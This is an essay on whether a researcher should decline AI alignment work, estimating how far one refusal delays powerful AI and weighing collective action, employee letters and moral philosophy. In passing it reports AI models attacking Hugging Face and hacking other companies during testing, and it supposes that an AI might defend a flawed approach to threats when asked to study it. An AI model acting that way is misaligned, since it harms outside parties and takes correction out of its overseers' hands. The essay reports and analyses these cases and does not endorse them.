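AI is also worse than people at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced safety researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, the result for any one model could be off by about ten percentage points.

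### DiGiovanni's consistency argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on s-risks, noticed that people take future AI researchers into account for some fields and not others. He often heard that s-risk research makes much less counterfactual difference than alignment research, because people can leave s-risk research to aligned AI if alignment goes well, and will have little hope of shaping the future if it goes badly. In *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, he replies that anyone who reasons this way should also discount alignment research, since OpenAI's alignment team mainly planned to delegate alignment work to AI, arguably including the hardest parts, and Anthropic planned to delegate some of it.

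His reply depends on two claims that he thinks many alignment researchers accept. One is that aligning AI on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do this anyway to get useful work out of their models. The other is that AI which only makes predictions and doesn't act on its own could help with the harder tasks at little risk of a takeover, even before anyone has solved alignment.

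The first claim has held up well. Companies adopted RLHF for commercial reasons, and Chen and colleagues' agents can already fix many failures that a benchmark can detect. The second claim fits current practice badly, because the AI systems now doing research are agents that write code and run experiments. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a company can't assume an AI is safe to use as a researcher just because it isn't superhuman yet.

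Discounting human work in both fields because of delegation to AI doesn't settle which field to choose. If delegation halves the value of that work in both, whichever field was better before is still better. One reader replied that they already discounted alignment research for this reason, and someone who does so can still prefer alignment research.

There is also a good reason for the two discounts to differ. People need some alignment before they can trust AI with important research, but they could leave some s-risk research until afterwards. DiGiovanni would probably agree that alignment research is more likely to change the chance of misalignment than s-risk research is to change the chance of an s-risk, but he thinks people exaggerate the difference.

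His argument can be taken further, because an AI that can do a piece of research won't do it unless somebody asks. Companies have commercial reasons to use AI for alignment research but may have none to use it for s-risk research, so s-risk researchers are harder to replace in this respect. Cheap AI researchers would partly offset this, since a small charity could then pay for work it couldn't find staff to do.

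### What people have to do before they delegate

The usual reply to DiGiovanni is that people must do some alignment work themselves before they can safely hand over the rest. He accepts this but argues that the same reasons apply to work on s-risks.

People need practice at alignment, and at working out how to prevent conflicts between AI systems, to recognise good work and to give AI examples to learn from. Working on either problem also shows how hard it is. If it is very hard, developers may decide not to deploy some kinds of AI.

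DiGiovanni's other reason is that if each generation of AI helps to align the next, a mistake in the first can carry through to all the others. He thinks an AI's tendency to get into destructive conflicts may depend on its decision theory (its rules for choosing, including when others are trying to predict its choice) and its priors (what it believes before it sees any evidence). Either could go wrong early, even in an AI with good values. An AI with a bad approach to threats might then defend that approach when people asked it to study the question, so they can't safely leave this work until later.

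*Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, an essay by a Harvard professor, gives a different reason not to wait. It argues that there will be no clear gap between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of powerful AI, so there may be no period in which AI can solve alignment before the stakes are high. Many solutions also depend on systems that take years to build. For example, finding a software flaw helps much less if the developer has no secure way to send out a fix. The essay therefore recommends always devoting a fixed, sufficiently large share of computing to safety.

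Some suffering-related work has the same need for preparation. Developers could start now to test for spite during training and to keep records that would later help them tell whether a model can suffer. There is a particular reason to start with the records. A company that automates its research may run enormous numbers of AI researchers, and if they can suffer, they will suffer while they work, before they have answered any questions about it.

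Other questions can wait longer, such as which distant futures would contain the most suffering. They seem well suited to a later and wiser AI, unless value lock-in happens first. DiGiovanni also mentions reducing the race between AI companies, a nontechnical task that seems hard to delegate at any stage.

### How soon an AI could do her project

METR's trend gives a rough estimate of when an AI could do a researcher's project. Suppose her main project would take her a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 74 times the longest horizon METR measured. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and would then succeed at such projects half the time. OpenAI's agents manage about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and starting from a three-hour horizon instead gives 34 months. Naam thinks progress on real tasks is slower than METR's trend, which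 would make the wait longer still.

METR measured the trend, but extending it to a year-long project is an inference, and the trend applies only to work whose results are easy to check. For the next year or two, her more likely substitute is another researcher who uses AI. If research has doubled in speed, a rival who would have made her discovery a year after her would now make it six months after her. If her refusal removes half a researcher from the field on average, the expected delay falls from six months to three.

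If AI multiplies every researcher's output equally, she keeps the same share of the field's progress, and the formula still gives a date shift of 6.6 minutes for five years' work. If AI systems instead work as extra researchers, they increase N. Adding the equivalent of 60,000 people to the original 20,000 would reduce her shift to under two minutes. If powerful AI also arrived after two years instead of five, her shift would be about 40 seconds.

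### Computing and the people who direct it

As AI systems that do research become cheaper, computer chips should matter more than headcount, both for running the agents and for testing their ideas. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers already use up to $23,000 of computing a day on agents. That is about 24 times the cost of an eight-hour day of human work at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn counted for their experts' salaries.

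That doesn't prove that chips limit progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. But if chips are scarce, other researchers' agents can't use the chips that the new researcher's agents are using. Her contribution is then the difference between what she gets out of those chips and what a colleague would have gotten.

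This difference could be large for someone who decides what many agents work on. Suppose a team leader controls 1% of the research computing at the company that will build powerful AI first, and gets 10% more out of it than her replacement would. If progress is proportional to what the company gets from its computing, the company's research goes 0.1% faster, which saves about 17.5 hours over two years. With a spillover of 0.2, she brings powerful AI forward by 3.5 hours. An ordinary researcher in the original example would bring it forward by less than three minutes in the same time.

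Nobody has measured how much better one leader's choices are than another's. The evidence that AI can't yet make these choices is better, but still indirect. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI says people set its research priorities, and its agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026. Researchers may have preferred to do that planning themselves. But Baig and colleagues' results suggest that AI is worse than people at it, though they think future models could close the gap. Even if AI can't replace a team leader, another person might.

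The researcher might also be offered a job helping AI choose good research projects, and the spillover from that could be unusually high. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a critic objected that a benchmark for judging safety research is almost the same as one for judging research in general, and that Anthropic could use it to improve its models. A defender of the benchmark replied that it's unclear how well training on one kind of hard-to-check research carries over to another, and that models would be much stronger by now if it carried over easily. If it does carry over, a researcher who taught AI to choose better alignment projects would also be teaching it to choose better capabilities projects, and the company could use that skill in every copy of the model.

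## What abstaining changes, the date or one's influence

If the researcher turns the job down, a colleague, a new hire or an AI system will probably do most of her work. On average assumptions, her refusal delays powerful AI by 6.6 minutes. If she refuses quietly, nobody outside the company will know that she refused or why. Abstaining looks more promising if other people join in.

### From one refusal to thousands

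If fifty people who share her worries decline alignment jobs, and each delays powerful AI by 6.6 minutes, together they delay it by 5.5 hours.

That figure could be too low, because it assumes that each refusal removes only half a post from the field. If the fifty all specialise in one narrow subject, employers may run out of replacements, and the delay could double to 11 hours. If they would all have joined a single leading company that has 2,000 researchers and keeps its methods secret, the delay is 55 hours. A group can also have a larger effect than its members would separately, as may have happened with Anthropic's first 50 or so staff when rumours of their chatbot reached OpenAI.

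Exceptional people would change the figure most. If fifty researchers who each contribute 44 times the average abstained, they would delay powerful AI by about ten days. But people who happen to agree about the risks of AI are unlikely to all be that exceptional.

For larger groups, the square-root rule gives these delays to progress that would otherwise take five years:

| Who abstains | Share of posts left empty | Delay |
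|---|---|---|
| One alignment researcher | Half | 6.6 minutes |
| Fifty alignment researchers | Half | 5.5 hours |
| All 620 technical safety workers | All | Just under 6 days |
| 2,000 of 20,000 capabilities researchers | All | 14 weeks |
| 10,000 of 20,000 capabilities researchers | All | 2 years |

The delay depends on who abstains and how many do. The people whose absence would delay powerful AI by months are mostly capabilities researchers, who are less likely to want to abstain. If the whole alignment field abstained, the world would lose most of its safety research and gain very little time, unless companies held back their systems until somebody solved the safety problems.

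### What abstainers give up

An employee can affect more than how soon advanced AI arrives. She may help decide which problems her team studies, whom it hires and how the company's models behave. If she is respected, her recommendations can bring in people who share her concerns. If she cares most about suffering, she could press the company to test its models for spite.

The friend's argument about replacement applies to this influence too. Somebody else would go to the same meetings, and if they had the same priorities, the company would make much the same decisions. In his 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik doubted that early thinking about AI risk had enormous counterfactual value, partly because society would "pick up the slack" as the topic became more prominent. A few months later he added that interest had grown far sooner than he had imagined. A researcher with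 ordinary safety concerns may therefore have little influence that her replacement wouldn't have. Concern about s-risks is much rarer, so a suffering-focused researcher's influence in meetings may be harder to replace than her research.

Like-minded people lose more of this influence per person when they abstain together. Suppose five members of a twenty-person alignment team care about s-risks. If one leaves, the other four can still raise the subject, but if all five leave, perhaps nobody will. Five departures delay AI five times as long as one, but the loss of influence may be much more than five times as great.

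Abstainers also have less to bargain with. Tomasik would rather bargain with the people who develop AI than oppose them. A researcher who helps her colleagues with their problems can reasonably ask them for a test that takes little work or a small share of the team's computing in return. An employee can also threaten to leave, but the threat is serious only if the company would struggle to replace her. The people with the most influence of this kind tend to be those who speed up AI most by staying.

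### Whether employees change what companies do

Employees have sometimes changed company policy. In 2018, thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, in which the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

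OpenAI's staff had a quicker success in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. OpenAI couldn't have replaced nearly all its staff, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. However, the employees were defending a chief executive, and it may be harder to get 90% of a company to threaten to leave over safety.

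A later protest concerned whether other companies would accept terms that one had refused. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

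Resignations have a mixed record. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project, left OpenAI in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI broke up the team he had led, and he went to Anthropic to do similar work. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left that year, helped change one OpenAI policy. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Dario Amodei's departure, which gave OpenAI a new competitor, probably had the largest consequences.

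These cases are a poor sample because they all made the news. An employee who tries to persuade her manager in a meeting leaves no public record, whether or not she succeeds.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the next day the total had passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

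The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They didn't ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want one. They wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to.

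Signing a letter could delay AI more than refusing a job, and the letter's signatories kept their jobs. If an agreement slowed every company by a tenth, progress that would have taken five years would take nearly seven months longer. To match the 6.6-minute delay from refusing a job, one signature would have to raise the chance of such an agreement by about one in 44,000. If all 1,134 original signatories contributed equally, the letter would have to raise the chance by 2.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether it did, but an increase of that size isn't absurd to hope for.

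It is hard to tell what the letter changed. The signatories faced little resistance from their employers, since Amodei signed it himself and OpenAI issued a statement (quoted by Mowshowitz) supporting work on such tools. A week earlier, OpenAI had also revealed that its models had hacked into other companies during testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said AI development might have to be paced.

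In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to "pace the frontier", in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They used the letter's phrase but gave the alarming behaviour of AI models as their reason, so the letter may have influenced their wording but not their decision to act.

Someone who had refused to work in the industry couldn't have signed the letter. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that every signatory worked at a company building frontier models. Much of the letter's appeal came from competitors publicly agreeing that they might need to slow down.

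### Refusing as an example to others

A person who refuses a job can still say why in public. In a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who considers working on chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise do it. He argues that taking the job might make such research more respectable among the scientist's colleagues. A principled refusal might slightly improve the moral climate of science, and would let the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

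Glover accepts that this depends on who refuses. People might have paid attention to Bertrand Russell, but most scientists attract much less interest. If Christiano announced that he was quitting alignment work for good, other researchers would want to know why. They would probably not hear about a recent graduate who declined a job by email.

A public refusal can have more effect if it leads others to refuse. Glover calls this a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If each refusal leads, on average, to half of another, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two refusals and a delay of about 13 minutes. If each leads to nine-tenths of another, the total is ten refusals and 66 minutes. Refusals will keep spreading until there is no one left to persuade only if each leads to at least one more. There is little sign of such a spiral, since more than 2,000 people applied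 to a single alignment fellowship in 2026.

### Reasons that don't depend on the date

Some people would refuse the work even if they were sure that refusing would change nothing. In Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, George is a chemist who could get a weapons job and has strong practical reasons to accept it. He has poor health, small children and trouble finding other work, and whoever took the job instead would probably pursue the research more eagerly. His refusal wouldn't set an example either, because he isn't in a public enough position.

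Williams still sides with George. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism*, he argues that a person's actions come from his deepest commitments. Utilitarianism treats George's opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, which he should give up whenever doing so would increase the total. Williams thinks this cuts George off from his own convictions, and so attacks his integrity in the most literal sense. But he doesn't think integrity settles every case. In another of his examples, soldiers are about to kill twenty captives but will free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other, and Williams thinks Jim probably should.

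If helping to build powerful AI would violate the researcher's deepest commitments, she has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on whether refusing changes AI's arrival date or her influence. That reason is weaker if her deepest commitment is to preventing suffering, because the job might help her do that. MacAskill makes this point about an environmentalist who can't bear to work for a petrochemical company. If the environmentalist could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, he thinks her aversion rests on a mistake. He also cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

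MacAskill argues that taking a harmful job can leave nobody worse off. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately managed the factories less efficiently than someone else would have.

The alignment job differs because others may only partly replace the researcher's work if she refuses it, so some of the harm she fears wouldn't happen without her. MacAskill compares cases like this to bombing an arms factory to end a war sooner, knowing that some civilians will die. The harm is a side effect, but the benefit must still be much greater than the harm. A researcher who accepts this standard should want her safety work to do considerably more good than she does harm by speeding up AI.

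She couldn't sensibly copy Schindler by taking the job and working slowly, because she would be holding back safety research as well. It would also require constant deception, and Glover doubts that people who practise that at work can keep it out of the rest of their lives. He also thinks self-disgust can destroy the motivation to behave morally.

MacAskill warns that people in lucrative careers may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. Similarly, a researcher who takes a job in good faith to influence a company may, after a few years, have changed her own views more than the company's.

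### Effects too small to notice

The 6.6 minutes may seem too little to matter. Glover answers this kind of argument with a story about a hundred bandits who steal lunch from a hundred villagers. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

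The story doesn't address the friend's view that someone else would take the same beans. But Glover's reasoning applies to the 6.6 minutes, because that figure already allows for replacement.

Derek Parfit makes a similar point about small chances in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He uses an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested American state has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election. The vote may still be worth casting, because the result affects two hundred million people.

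The same arithmetic gives a value to a few extra minutes of preparation. Suppose an extra year would take one percentage point off the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. An extra 6.6 minutes would then lower that chance by about one in eight million. In a world of eight billion people, that would save about a thousand lives on average.

But the safety research she would have done also affects a great many people. Suppose the roughly 620 people in technical AI safety lower the same risk by a tenth of a percentage point over five years. With square-root returns, adding half a researcher lowers it by about one in 2.5 million, which is three times the benefit of the delay, so she should take the job. The two effects would be equal if the whole field lowered the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. These inputs are invented, but they show how small a safety benefit can outweigh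 a delay of a few minutes. People with suffering-focused views can make the same comparison for s-risks. Some of them think the field's work does nothing to reduce s-risks or increases them, and in that case even a tiny useful delay favours refusing.

### What people do together

Parfit also thought it a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. He imagines two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes any difference, given what the other does, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. Parfit answers that each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together kills him.

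So the friend can't defend every job by saying that someone else would do it. Taking part could be wrong even for someone entirely replaceable if alignment researchers together did more harm than good, but Parfit's principle doesn't count against joining them if they do more good. Parfit adds that there is no moral reason to join a group that is already large enough to do all the good it can, which may be true of the most crowded junior posts.

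Parfit says that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that could achieve something better together, and whether they could persuade the group to do it. On this view, a researcher who thinks a joint slowdown would help, and who could persuade others to support one, does too little if she only turns down a job.

A different argument for abstaining is that similar people tend to make similar choices. If she is one of fifty researchers who share the same values and have read the same arguments, her refusal is some evidence that the others will refuse too. Decision theorists disagree about whether that should matter to her. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of her choice, which gives a delay of 6.6 minutes. Evidential decision theory also counts what her choice indicates about other people. If each of the other 49 is 20 percentage points more likely to refuse when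 she does, she should expect about ten more refusals and a total delay of 71 minutes.

If a researcher's choice is correlated with other people's, the lost safety research grows in the same proportion as the delay, so the correlation doesn't by itself make refusing better than accepting. It matters when the effects aren't proportional, favouring refusal if a company would stop a dangerous project after losing enough people, and acceptance if the team would otherwise have nobody who cared about s-risks. Her choice is also likely to be correlated mainly with those of other worried alignment researchers, whose joint absence would hardly change the date.

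### When either of two teams would be enough

Suppose two teams are developing the same method, which will bring powerful AI ten days closer, and either would finish it without the other. If one team stops, the other still delivers the method, so each team's counterfactual effect is zero. If both stop, powerful AI arrives ten days later.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the ten days between them. It considers every order in which the teams could join the work and averages what each adds:

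- If Team A comes first, A adds ten days and B adds none.
- If Team B comes first, B adds ten days and A adds none.

Each team's average is five days. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Neither made a counterfactual difference, but each has a Shapley value of half the total. The measure can also divide responsibility between an employer and its applicants. If a post produces 100 units of benefit or harm and any of three applicants could fill it equally well, the employer's share is 75 and each applicant's is about 8.

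Sempere argues that people should choose whatever gives them the highest Shapley value. In one of his examples, twenty people can either work together on a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each do a separate project worth 10. If the other nineteen join the shared project, the last person's counterfactual effect from joining is the full 100, so she joins too if she is maximizing that effect. But each person's Shapley value is only 5 in the shared project and 10 in a separate one, so people who maximize Shapley value choose the separate projects, which are worth 200 in total.

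But following the same rule can lead someone to choose badly when other people's decisions are already settled. Parfit describes a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Four are already on their way. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she joins, she gets a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the four would have saved the miners without her, so the ten die needlessly. Parfit was criticising a simpler way of sharing credit, but the Shapley value also gives her twenty.

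A researcher deciding about a job should therefore use the counterfactual effect, taking other people's choices as fixed where she can't change them. Where she can help a group decide together, she should ask what the group's joint choice would change. If she works for one of the two teams and can't influence the other, she should expect no delay if her own team stops. If she can get both to stop, the delay is ten days. The Shapley value, which assigns five days to each team, may be a fair way to divide the blame afterwards, but neither team can delay powerful AI by five days.
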